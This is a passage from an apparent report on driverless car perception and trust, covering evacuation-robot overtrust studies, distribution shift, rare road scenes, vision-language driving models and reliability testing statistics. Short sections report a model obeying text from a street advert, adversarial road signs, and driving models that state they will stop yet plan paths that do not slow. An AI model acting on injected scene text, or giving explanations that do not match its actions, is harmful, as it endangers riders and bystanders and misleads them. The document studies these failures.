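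Even basic instructions could be confusing. A safety video told passengers to press an emergency button to release the door, while a sign on the door told them to pull the handle twice. One of the three companies' cars had an SOS button above the front passenger seat, but Deng and He found nothing in the car to explain it. Such flaws are cheap to fix, but they may leave a passenger unable to act on good evidence that something is wrong.

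### The people who did not choose the risk

For most people, the relevant question is whether a bystander can trust the system. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports that more than nine in ten American adults have never ridden in one, but anyone who walks or drives where these cars operate still depends on their perception. A pedestrian can look to a human driver for a nod or a wave, but when there is no driver, she has to judge from the car's movement whether it has detected her. By the time she sees that it isn't slowing down, she may already be in the road.

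One defence of exposing bystanders to the risk of driverless cars without their consent is that they never agreed to human drivers either. If a driverless car replaces a worse driver, bystanders are safer, whether or not anyone asked them. This is a good argument as long as the comparison holds for the particular person exposed. A fleet could injure fewer people overall while posing a greater danger to wheelchair users, for example, if its training data contained few of them. They would then be put at greater risk for the sake of other people's safety. A developer who wants to justify the risk to bystanders therefore needs results for different groups of them, as well as a total.

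A bystander's own attitude therefore can't justify the risk either. She might trust the cars completely because she has never thought about them, or distrust them because of a film. She can reasonably trust the institutions around the cars, if they deserve it. Israelsen and Ahmed call this institution-based trust, the belief that suitable regulations are in place. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom the public trusts because of the profession's education and regulation, without knowing them individually.

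Jacovi and Miller accept expert opinion as a legitimate source of trust for people who can't examine a system themselves. But they observe that the expert may have nothing at risk, and that someone still has to decide whether the expert is trustworthy. Passengers and bystanders need an outside reviewer who can see the developer's evidence and doesn't gain from approving the system. At present the public can't even find out how often remote staff help the cars.

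### Following a robot that has already failed

People can also ignore the evidence they have. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot they had seen make mistakes. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a meeting room. It took some volunteers straight there, but with others it first entered the wrong room and drove in circles.

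In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), researchers filled a corridor with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, although exit signs marked the way they had come in. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier.

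This experiment is close to the test Jacovi and Miller later proposed. The researchers made the robot perform worse, and reliance on it didn't fall. Only about 13 people saw the bad performance, so the true share who would refuse to follow could still be as high as a fifth. Following the robot also may not have been a mistake, since a robot that can't find a meeting room might still lead people to an exit. The participants' trust is harder to excuse in a follow-up, where the robot directed six people to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reported that two squeezed past a couch to get in, two waited beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit.

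On-screen experiments have produced a very different result. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, used a simulated office in which a robot led people to a room by an obviously roundabout route. When an emergency began, the robot pointed to one exit while a crowd ran towards another. In an earlier experiment with the same set-up, 12% of participants followed the robot and 78% followed the crowd. The absence of smoke and real danger could explain why so few followed the robot, but so could the presence of other people to copy.

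Professionals can be much less forgiving. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who said that a single mistake by an automated system would probably make pilots switch it off. Pilots have training and another way to fly the aircraft, whereas Robinette's volunteers faced smoke and had a machine that seemed competent. A robotaxi passenger is more like the volunteers because she can't take over the driving.

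Studies of real passengers have so far recorded what they say and feel. Xiong and He (2025) asked 30 people to think aloud during their first ride in a fully driverless taxi. Cautious driving and a clear display increased their trust. Some of Deng and He's 18 interviewees were anxious because they could not intervene, while others felt safer than with a human driver who speeds or picks arguments. All 18 were under 30 and had chosen to ride, so they can't represent the public.

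Neither study shows whether the passengers' trust was warranted. Cautious driving is part of good performance, but a cautious car can still miss a person lying in the road, and a clear display can make a weak system look competent. Researchers could not ethically degrade a taxi's perception on a public street to see whether its passengers noticed, though they could try it on a closed track.

### Do explanations justify trust?

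Shen argues that a system can be trusted even if it is not interpretable, meaning that people cannot understand how it reaches its outputs. Many people hold the opposite view, which Shen quotes from NIST, the American standards agency, among others. Trust concerns what the system will do, and someone who can run it on any input can gather the evidence needed to judge it by observing what it does. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients who at first check their pulse gradually come to rely on their pacemakers.

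Shen also denies that interpretability is enough to justify trust. Programmers can sometimes judge a short program by reading it, but they test a long one because they would miss too much by reading alone. Similarly, in medicine, a convincing account of how a drug should work does not replace a trial.

The second half of the argument is stronger. The first half depends on testers being able to run the system on the situations that matter, and nobody has a complete set of those for an open environment. Shen acknowledges that testing may take enormous effort and that interpretability can help where data are short, particularly in finding faults. In one example, researchers discovered that a classifier was using spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, so they could predict that it would fail on pictures of sauce without a spoon before they had collected any. Explanations like this are better at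 justifying distrust than trust. If engineers found that a pedestrian detector depended heavily on moving legs, they would have good reason to doubt it for wheelchair users, but if its reasoning looked sensible, they could not conclude that it had no other faults.

This applies to engineers who can check an explanation. Passengers and bystanders usually can't, and explanations may influence them regardless of content. Nayyar and colleagues tested this in their simulated emergency by having the robot give each of 240 people one of four messages.

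| Robot's message | Share who followed |
|---|---|
| No message (earlier experiment) | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| The request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The increase from 12% to 25% for an empty explanation was not statistically significant, so this experiment doesn't show that meaningless reasons persuade people. The last two messages did make a significant difference compared with no message. Nayyar and colleagues call the final message informative, but it was false, because the two exits were equally far away. It was still the most persuasive, even though it came from a robot that had just led people the long way round. In a second experiment, a much longer explanation persuaded no more people and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

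Jacovi and Miller are more hopeful about explanations, but only if the user understands the system's true reasoning and that reasoning matches what the user has good grounds to expect. A layperson who doesn't know how a good lidar detector should work can't meet the second condition, however clear the explanation. The passenger who read "sensor lost" would have found it more useful to learn whether the car could still drive safely and what it was about to do.

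### Grading trust for spacecraft

Space agencies grade the maturity of a technology from 1 to 9. Hobbs and colleagues, from American military, space and intelligence organisations, propose separate scales for an autonomous system's readiness and for people's trust in it. Comparing the two indicates whether people trust the system more or less than its readiness justifies.

The trust scale starts with the people who build the system and ends with those who use it. At levels 1 and 2, the designer finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable. At level 3, a tester must agree, and at level 4, the tester must agree across a range of conditions, including some that could cause errors. Levels 5 to 7 require an operator to agree, first in simulation, then in a relevant environment, and finally in real operations. At level 8, the operator must agree under varied conditions, again including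 ones known to cause errors. At level 9, the whole community of operators accepts and understands the system.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe ways to move up the scale without taking the full risk at once. Operators can let the software choose an action but not carry it out, to compare its choice with their own. Two satellites can rehearse a close approach while 50 km apart, using software that treats the distance as 1 km.

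The scale's best feature is that it requires people to watch the system in conditions where it might fail, because trust formed only in favorable conditions is likely to be too high. But its levels measure whether people accept a system, and people can be wrong to accept one. All 26 of Robinette's volunteers, for example, accepted the robot's guidance. Detecting that kind of error requires the separate measure of readiness, and neither scale sets a maximum failure rate.

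The trust scale also leaves out bystanders. Hobbs and colleagues cite a list of stakeholders in an autonomous system that includes the community and its "personal safety, property and finances", but no level of the scale requires the agreement of anyone in the community except operators. This omission matters less for a satellite than for a car, which shares the road with people who have no part in operating it.

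## Why do classifiers that pass their tests fail in the open world?

A classifier can pass a fair, well-run test and still fail in the open world because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images. Engineers collect a large set of labelled pictures, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. If it labels 98% of the test pictures correctly, it will probably do about as well on new pictures from the same cities, cameras and seasons, labelled by the same rules. The score is a poor guide to its accuracy on pictures from any other source, such as the same city in a different season.

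### What an average can hide

A classifier's error rate in use is an average over the conditions it meets:

*E* = *q*₁*e*₁ + *q*₂*e*₂ + …

where each *e* is the error rate in one condition and each *q* is the share of cases that fall under it. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in dry daylight and 10% on wet nights. If wet nights supply 5% of the pedestrians in the test set, the overall miss rate is 1.45%. With 10,000 pedestrians in the set, sampling error is only about a quarter of a percentage point either way. But on a winter evening shift, when 60% of the pedestrians appear on wet nights, the same detector misses 6.4% of them.

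A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train and test a classifier and the data it receives in use. A change in how often wet nights occur is manageable if engineers have measured the error rates on wet nights and in other conditions, because they can then calculate the average error rate for any mix. If the test data contain no wet nights, engineers have no error rate for them and cannot calculate that average.

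An average score can also mislead when the conditions of use match those of the test. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) tested how well three small AI models judged the hazards in 500 images of roads in Bangladesh. The model with the best overall score for severity got 61.2% right but recognised none of the 58 most severe cases.

### Rain, dirt and new places

Rain, glare and dirt on the lens change an image's pixels but not the object in it, and training may have done little to determine how a classifier responds to the changed image. *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Langford, 2022) describes a classifier that scored 91% on a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Simulated raindrops on the lens left the label correct in some cases and made it wrong in others, depending on their size and position, and there was no way to know beforehand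 which drops would cause an error.

Langford then wrote a program that searched for raindrops with the most varied effects on the classifier. Large drops near the centre of the picture produced the widest range of effects. When he retrained the classifier on such images, it did better on test images with simulated drops. Developers can therefore reduce the errors caused by a condition they have thought of and can simulate. However, retraining a classifier to handle raindrops does not guarantee that it will handle mud.

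Whole driving models can also do worse when they are tested on data from a different source than their training data. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 20,000 clips of difficult driving in American cities and scored the paths that models planned, out of 100. On these clips, a model trained on them scored 65.0, while the same design trained on NAVSIM, an older collection of mostly ordinary driving, scored 52.6. On NAVSIM, a model trained on the difficult clips scored 72.7, against 82.0 for one trained on NAVSIM itself. Huang and colleagues warn that different sensors and scoring methods may explain part of these gaps. This complicates the comparison of datasets, but models in use also have to cope with a change of sensor when a company fits new cameras to its cars.

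A new country can bring unfamiliar traffic as well as unfamiliar streets. In the Bangladesh test, one model assigned the hazard category for rickshaws and similar vehicles to 85.2% of the images, although that category was correct for only 41.0%. The model often labelled a conspicuous rickshaw as the hazard when the main hazard was a pedestrian, a damaged road or a large vehicle blocking the view. Its accuracy was 38.2%, the best of the three models. If each image has one correct category, a program that always answered "rickshaw" would have done slightly better. The researchers didn't run a matching test in another country, such as Germany, so it's unclear how much of the failure comes from the change of country and how much from the models' general weakness.

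### Things the classifier has no name for

A standard classifier turns its scores into shares that add up to 1 across the categories it knows. If those are "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle", a mattress in the road might come out as 70% vehicle, because the classifier can't assign a share to anything else. This is why Dietterich's drifting newspaper gets an ordinary label. *VOLA* (2026) lists two other possible outcomes, in which the software ignores the object or treats it as part of the background. In either case, the planner receives no obstacle.

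Adding categories is of limited help. *2COOOL* (2025), a proposal for a workshop on hazards that fall outside the labels, cites a survey which found that even driving datasets with dozens of categories lack the variety of rare examples needed to test for unusual events. An engineer also has to specify what each new category means for the planner. Without that information, software that correctly labels a mattress still can't determine whether to brake for it. VOLA's developers therefore trained their model in a simulator to predict properties that matter for driving instead of names. They report that it also works on real scenes and on obstacles outside its training categories.

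Researchers have made much faster progress at detecting unknown objects than at identifying them. They often score detection with average precision, which reaches 100 when a method ranks every pixel of an unknown object above every pixel of ordinary road scenery. On Lost & Found, a test with unexpected objects on the road, a simple method from 2017 scored 40.3 and a method from 2025 scored 93.1, according to *OoDDINO* (2025). The newer method also scored 95.2 on RoadAnomaly, a set of images containing things outside the 19 categories of a widely used street dataset. But RoadAnomaly has just 60 images, so it covers very few of the things that can turn up on a road. These scores also don't show whether a car can use such methods to judge when to distrust its own labels.

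### The long tail

Most driving consists of a few common situations. The rest is a very large number of rare ones, which engineers call the long tail. A fleet can routinely encounter situations that a single driver rarely sees. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week, and a ladder slides off a van just ahead once in a million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter this about once in 83 years, while the fleet would encounter it about four times a week.

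Rarer scenes cause more trouble, because there are so many kinds of them. Imagine 1,000 kinds of scene that each occur once in 100 million miles. The fleet meets any given kind only about twice a year, but it meets one or other of them 40 times a week. Recording more miles for training helps, though slowly at first:

| Miles recorded for training | Kinds never recorded | Weekly encounters with a kind never recorded |
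|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 82% | 33 |
| 100 million | 37% | 15 |
| 200 million | 14% | 5 |
| 500 million | 0.7% | Fewer than 1 |

The real decline would be slower than this, because some scenes are rarer still, occurring once in a billion miles rather than once in 100 million. A classifier also usually needs more than one recording of a scene to learn to recognise it.

Waymo has published a measurement of how rare difficult driving scenes are. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used fixed rules and an AI model to search driving logs covering 6,391,012 miles for things like animals or furniture in the road, complicated roadworks and vehicles cutting in. Only 6,888 miles matched, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept some 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total, or roughly one mile in 3,000. At that rate, the imaginary fleet above would cover more than 1,000 such miles every week. The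 share depends on what the company chose to look for, so it is a rough guide to how often Waymo's cars meet a scene worth studying, and is little help in estimating how often they handle one badly.

### Familiar things in rare combinations

A scene can combine familiar things in a way that is new to a classifier. The woman hit by an Uber test car in Tempe was pushing a bicycle, and the car's software had categories for both pedestrians and bicycles. Twenty kinds of road user, ten postures, ten degrees of concealment, ten backgrounds and ten kinds of light and weather make 200,000 combinations. A million labelled examples would include five of each combination if they were evenly spread, but in practice most would show people walking upright in good light.

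Fail2Drive, a simulation benchmark from 2026, compares how well driving programs complete standard situations and unusual ones, such as animal crossings and fully blocked roads. In results reported in *BLUE* (2026), a learned, camera-based program from 2022 completed 39.1% of the standard tests and 31.4% of the unusual ones, a relative drop of about a fifth. A hand-written program fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, but it received the exact position of everything from the simulator. The contrast suggests that recognising the scene is a large part of the difficulty, but it isn't conclusive, because the hand-written program also follows rules while the learned one imitates examples. BLUE's own system, which uses a language model to help it drive, completed 59.0% of the unusual tests, up from 55.0% for the system it builds on.

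### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Training rewards a classifier for using anything in the data that predicts the label. If nearly all the cyclists in the training images wear helmets, the classifier may come to depend on helmets, and the test won't expose this because nearly all the cyclists in the test images wear them too. The classifier may then fail to recognise a cyclist without a helmet. Researchers call clues like the helmet spurious, and the classifier in the earlier example relied on one when it recognised chocolate sauce by the spoon.

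Xu and colleagues point to earlier findings that programs scored well on nuScenes, a popular driving dataset, by extending the car's recent path and ignoring the cameras. This works because cars mostly continue as they were. If "keep going" is the right answer in 90% of test scenes, a program that always gives it will score 90%, even though it would hit any obstacle in its path.

Removing the image is a useful check on whether a model relies on it. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six openly available vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. The models had competitive scores on ordinary driving questions but made confident driving decisions even when they received no image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test called DriveBench, with 19,200 frames under 17 conditions that included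 damaged images and text alone. According to *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), DriveBench showed that models could still give plausible answers from hints in the question or from general knowledge. Someone reading those answers would have no sign that the camera had failed.

A model can also mistake an object for one that is more common in its training data. In *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026) show an older vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5, mistaking a clearly visible bollard for a traffic light. They found that the area of the image containing the bollard had little influence on the model's answer, and they attribute such errors to the scarcity of rare objects in the training data.

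### What the labels leave out

People decide which scenes enter a dataset and what counts as a label, and their rules can leave out cases that matter. The same rules usually shape the test set, so failures on the excluded cases don't lower a classifier's score.

Dashcam collections over-represent crashes because people mostly save footage of them. Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, found that 93.6% of the annotated clips in MM-AU, a large accident dataset, show collisions. Very few show skids, near misses or damaged roads. A model trained on these clips could learn to recognise an impact much better than the danger that precedes it, which a car needs to recognise while there is still time to brake.

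Huang and colleagues included an unusual object in their dataset only if it made the recorded car change its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lane. This rule excludes harmless objects, but it also excludes scenes in which the car should have reacted and didn't, from which a developer might learn the most. An AI model first selected clips from the front camera, and human experts reviewed only those it rated at least 5 out of 10 for difficulty. The experts rejected about 18% of these, but that figure doesn't show how many difficult scenes the model had rated too low for review.

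Waymo's search has a similar weakness. Its rules rely on labels that other software had already attached to the recordings, so a rule that searches for an object's label won't find scenes where that software missed the object. However, Waymo's staff also picked out some scenes by hand.

### Altered signs and objects

People can also cause these failures deliberately. Researchers have known for years that a carefully altered sign or object can make a classifier give the wrong label, or no label, while a human driver recognizes it easily. Such attacks often worked in the original studies, which mostly used academic classifiers.

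Published attacks on traffic sign recognition have worked much less well on cars people can buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on four commercial car models, in 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. Twenty-eight had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, but against certain functions the attacks worked every time.

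One likely reason for the low average is that the commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attempt to hide a sign therefore fails if the system reads the sign correctly even once on the approach. But memory makes false detections worse, because a sign that was never there also stays in memory. Wang and colleagues tested only driver-assistance systems and two types of sign, so their average can't be applied to driverless taxis. Even when the average is low, an attack can work every time on a particular car.

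### How much do vision-language models help?

Many developers hope that vision-language models will recognise more of the rare objects in the long tail. A driving classifier learns to recognise mattresses only if its training data contain them, whereas the vast collections of images and text used to train a vision-language model probably include thousands. Rare objects are still scarce in those collections, as the bollard example showed, but developers can partly compensate. Hu and colleagues built an add-on that sharpens a model's internal representation of rare objects and adds hints to the prompt about what the image may contain. It improved existing models on two benchmarks without retraining them, and with it LLaVA-1.5 recognised the bollard.

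The strongest recent systems are approaching human scores on questions about driving scenes. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 80.8, compared with 73.1 for earlier reference models and 88.1 for people. It also beat a specialist program at finding and outlining objects in pictures, by 89.1 to 78.4, but its error in estimating depth was about 40% higher than a specialist program's. A planner needs an obstacle's distance as well as its name, so a car would still need lidar or a dedicated depth program alongside such a model.

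Scores are far lower when the test consists only of rare and dangerous events. Manalu and colleagues showed 25 models 1,709 dashcam clips in 88 categories, about half of them without a collision, and asked about each clip in five different ways. The best model, GPT-5, explained the event correctly in 46.5% of clips when asked in the most favourable way, and in 34.8% on average across the five. None of the seven models tuned for driving averaged more than 10.0%. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right cause, road users and timing, though a car might still brake sensibly when its answer is partly wrong. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the test did not include GPT-6 Astra.

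The wording of the question made a large difference. When Manalu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to describe each clip, without hinting that anything was wrong, it identified the event 31.2% of the time. When they asked whether there was anything unusual or dangerous, it answered yes for 97.8% of clips. But every clip contained such an event, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%, and the test can't show how often GPT-5 would give a false alarm on an empty road. False alarms are a concern because *Same Clip, Different Moment* (2026) cites studies in which similar models overreacted to harmless scenes that resembled emergencies. It also cites studies in which such models missed brief events because they sampled too few frames.

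### New kinds of error

Vision-language models can report objects that aren't there, as conventional detectors can, but they can also invent events. Manalu and colleagues found that models invented vehicles, made up manoeuvres for real ones and described collisions as near misses. *VLADriveBench* (2026) measured how often driving models invent content in different situations. With a pedestrian in the car's lane at long range, ORION did so in 71.8% of cases and Nvidia's newer Alpamayo 1.5 in 19.4%. Alpamayo 1.5 invented nothing when a stopped car blocked the road, but when the stopped car was not in the way, it invented content in 21.7% of cases at close range, mostly by describing the parked car as doing something.

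These models can also read text in a scene, which helps with temporary road signs but lets other people's text affect the car's decisions. In examples from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model treated an advert in a street scene as an instruction and selected a right turn. When told to drive forward, it did so despite a "Road Closed" sign. A filter that checked whether the text was relevant prevented the wrong turn. The examples show that such errors can happen, but not how often.

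Even a model that describes a hazard correctly may not brake enough to avoid it. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) placed hazards directly in the path of driving models, including two Alpamayo models that explain their reasoning in words before planning a path. The Alpamayo models detected the hazard and correctly concluded that the car should slow down or stop, but in most cases their planned path did not slow enough to avoid a collision. They still collided in most cases when told outright to stop immediately. This error may seriously mislead a passenger who reads the explanation on a screen and expects the car to act on it.

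Explaining a decision also takes time. When Huang and colleagues had their own driving model write out its reasoning before planning, each decision took 1.7 seconds instead of 0.2, and the planning score did not improve. A car at 50 km/h covers about 24 metres in 1.7 seconds. Training on explanations did help the model, even when it wrote none while driving.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) concludes that models which reason in words handle rare scenes better than conventional models do. Its scores support this for two of the three reasoning models it tested. Alpamayo 1.5 and OneVL averaged 4.7 and 3.9, against 3.3 and 3.5 for two conventional models, but the third, AutoVLA, averaged 3.1. Most of these averages fall in a range that the scoring scheme associates with ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed.

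Training on rare scenes brings larger gains. After Huang and colleagues tuned a small open model on their difficult clips, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about where things were rose from 41.2% to 92.0%, compared with 69.2% for Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions about what the car should do, it rose from 53.6% to 70.0%. But the test clips came from the same fleet and the same selection process as the training clips, so, as with every held-back test, the scores don't measure how the model would do on scenes unlike those it was trained on. ReactBench-AD compared successive training stages of two driving models and found that further training to improve everyday driving could make a model worse at avoiding a sudden hazard.

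## How reliable must perception be, and how much testing would show it?

No classifier will recognise everything on an open road, so engineers have to decide how many failures to accept, which they can work out from the number of accidents people will tolerate. Showing that a car meets this requirement is much harder, because the worst failures are so rare that a car could drive for years without one and still be too dangerous.

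### From tolerable deaths to tolerable misses

Suppose a developer wants its robotaxis to be no more dangerous than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, put the human record for 2013 at 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. A short formula turns either rate into a requirement for perception:

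*m* = *A* / (*h* × *s*)

Here *A* is the number of deaths (or injuries) per mile that the developer will accept from missed pedestrians. A hazardous encounter is one in which the car will hit a pedestrian unless somebody reacts. The number of hazardous encounters per mile is *h*, and *s* is the share of missed encounters that end in death (or injury). The result, *m*, is the share of hazardous encounters in which perception is allowed to fail to report the person in time.

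| Step | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Human rate per mile | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Part allotted to missed pedestrians (*A*) | One tenth: 1.09 × 10⁻⁹ | One tenth: 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Hazardous encounters per mile (*h*) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Missed encounters that end this way (*s*) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Allowed misses per encounter (*m*) | About 1 in 900,000 | About 1 in 65,000 |

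Only the top row comes from data, and the other inputs are assumptions for illustration. The developer leaves nine tenths of the total for other perception errors, bad planning, worn tyres and the mistakes of other drivers. The developer also assumes that many pedestrians get out of the way or survive being hit.

The limit based on deaths is stricter, at roughly one miss in a million encounters. A fleet driving four million miles a week would have 40,000 hazardous encounters a week. At that limit, it would miss someone about twice a year and kill someone about every five years. If the fleet worked only in crowded city centres and had a hazardous encounter every 10 miles instead of every 100, the limit would fall to one miss in ten million. A detector with the same error rate in two operational design domains can therefore be reliable enough for one but not the other.

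### Why accuracy per image misleads

Published tests usually score a detector on single images, but a car has many chances to detect the same pedestrian. Suppose a detector misses 1% of the pedestrians in each frame and has ten frames in which to find one before the car must brake. If the misses were independent from frame to frame, it would miss her in all ten with probability 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is a hundred trillion times lower than the requirement.

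A detector's misses aren't independent, because ten frames taken within a second show almost the same scene. If the detector misses 1% of frames, and a miss in one frame raises the chance of a miss in the next to 90%, it will miss all ten in about one encounter in 260.

Some misses last for the whole encounter. Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 involves something the detector never recognises, such as a person in a bulky carnival costume. The miss rate per encounter is then at least 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high, however well the detector does with everyone else. But the average miss rate per image rises only from 1% to 1.01%. Halving the detector's errors on ordinary pedestrians would greatly reduce the miss rate per image but leave the car about as dangerous as before.

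In other fields a requirement per input makes more sense. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a computer that handles ten inputs a second and whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. Its probability of failure per input can then be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Their calculation treats every wrong output as a system failure and every input as an independent trial. The first assumption is too strict for perception, because a car can tolerate missing a pedestrian in a single frame. Assuming that inputs are independent is far too generous.

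False alarms need a separate limit because the software can raise one at any moment, not only when a pedestrian is near. At 25 miles an hour and ten decisions a second, a car makes 1,440 decisions a mile. If the developer tolerates one needless emergency stop in 10,000 miles, the software can make that mistake at most once in about 14 million decisions.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) suggests counting decisions of this kind instead of camera frames when judging a safety monitor, the software that checks whether the car's plan is safe. It acknowledges that successive decisions may still be linked and that false alarms are hard to count. After the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct it with a model.

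### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a death. If the true rate is *p* deaths per mile, the probability of this record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. So if the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a record this good would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper limit. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/*n*, because that probability also depends on what was known about the car before the test.

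For a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet with exactly this death rate would average about three deaths over that distance, so a record of no deaths would be evidence that the fleet's true rate is lower.

A clean record is also the cheapest case. The distances grow if the developer wants to measure its cars' death rate or show that they are better than human drivers:

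| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate like the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

At the distances in the bottom row, the developer has an 80% chance of proving the improvement if it is real. For an improvement of 5%, the distance needed to prove a lower death rate rises to 215 billion miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, so nobody could do it before deciding whether to allow the cars on the road. The human death rate also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

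A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on the System Safety mailing list, accepts this arithmetic but asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The point is fair, and Waymo's crash statistics already draw on far more driving than Kalra and Paddock thought practical. But although a larger fleet would finish the test sooner, it would still expose the public to unproven cars for just as many miles.

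Developers can learn more from each mile by counting the pedestrians a car fails to detect as well as those it kills. To show fewer than one such miss in a million encounters, a car needs three million encounters in a row without a miss, or 300 million miles at one encounter every 100 miles. Using deaths alone would take about ten times as many miles, because only one miss in ten is fatal. A single miss would raise the number of encounters needed from three million to about 4.7 million.

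This saving depends on the developer's estimate of how many misses are fatal, and on finding the misses, which the car's own log may not record.

### Why more testing runs out

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars existed. The most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Littlewood and Strigini later recalled, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that requirements like this prompted the 1993 paper. At 25 miles an hour, the death rate for human driving is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 270 times the aviation figure. A company with a large fleet can therefore show that its cars are about as safe as human drivers. Showing that they are a hundred times safer would be nearly as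 difficult as showing that an airliner meets its requirement.

Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated how long a test would take to produce one failure. If a system fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in ten hours, the average wait is 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would reduce the average to 114 years.

Engineers could instead fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six small programs. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also saw diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than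 fourfold. Returns diminish because testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are rarer and take longer to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Testing redundant detectors separately shows how reliable they are together only if their misses are independent. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters, and testers would need only about 3,000 encounters without a miss for each detector instead of three million for the pair. But if both are nearly perfect in good weather and each independently misses 10% of people in heavy spray, which affects 1% of encounters, each still misses one in 1,000 overall, yet both miss the same person once in 10,000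 encounters, because the spray makes the same encounters hard for both.

For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini expect even separately written programs to fail together. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Testing can expose a strong correlation between failures but can't rule out a weak one. If two programs failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably miss it, yet the pair could be a thousand times less reliable than independence implies.

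If an observer knows only that a system has run for *t* hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is one half. Showing that the median time to the next failure is a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. Littlewood and Strigini derived this from one way of representing the observer's ignorance, but other choices would not reduce the required testing by the several orders of magnitude needed to make it feasible. They concluded that engineers might build a system this reliable and not know it until after a very great deal of use.

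### Adding what engineers already believe

Developers know something about a car before it drives. They may have tested its emergency braking separately or built similar cars that worked well. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people could justify one, and when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the details of the prior.

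*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less. An assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the car meets an ambitious engineering goal *ε*, and a lower bound on any real car's failure rate. Many distributions fit these statements, and the method reports the result from the one that least supports the claim in question.

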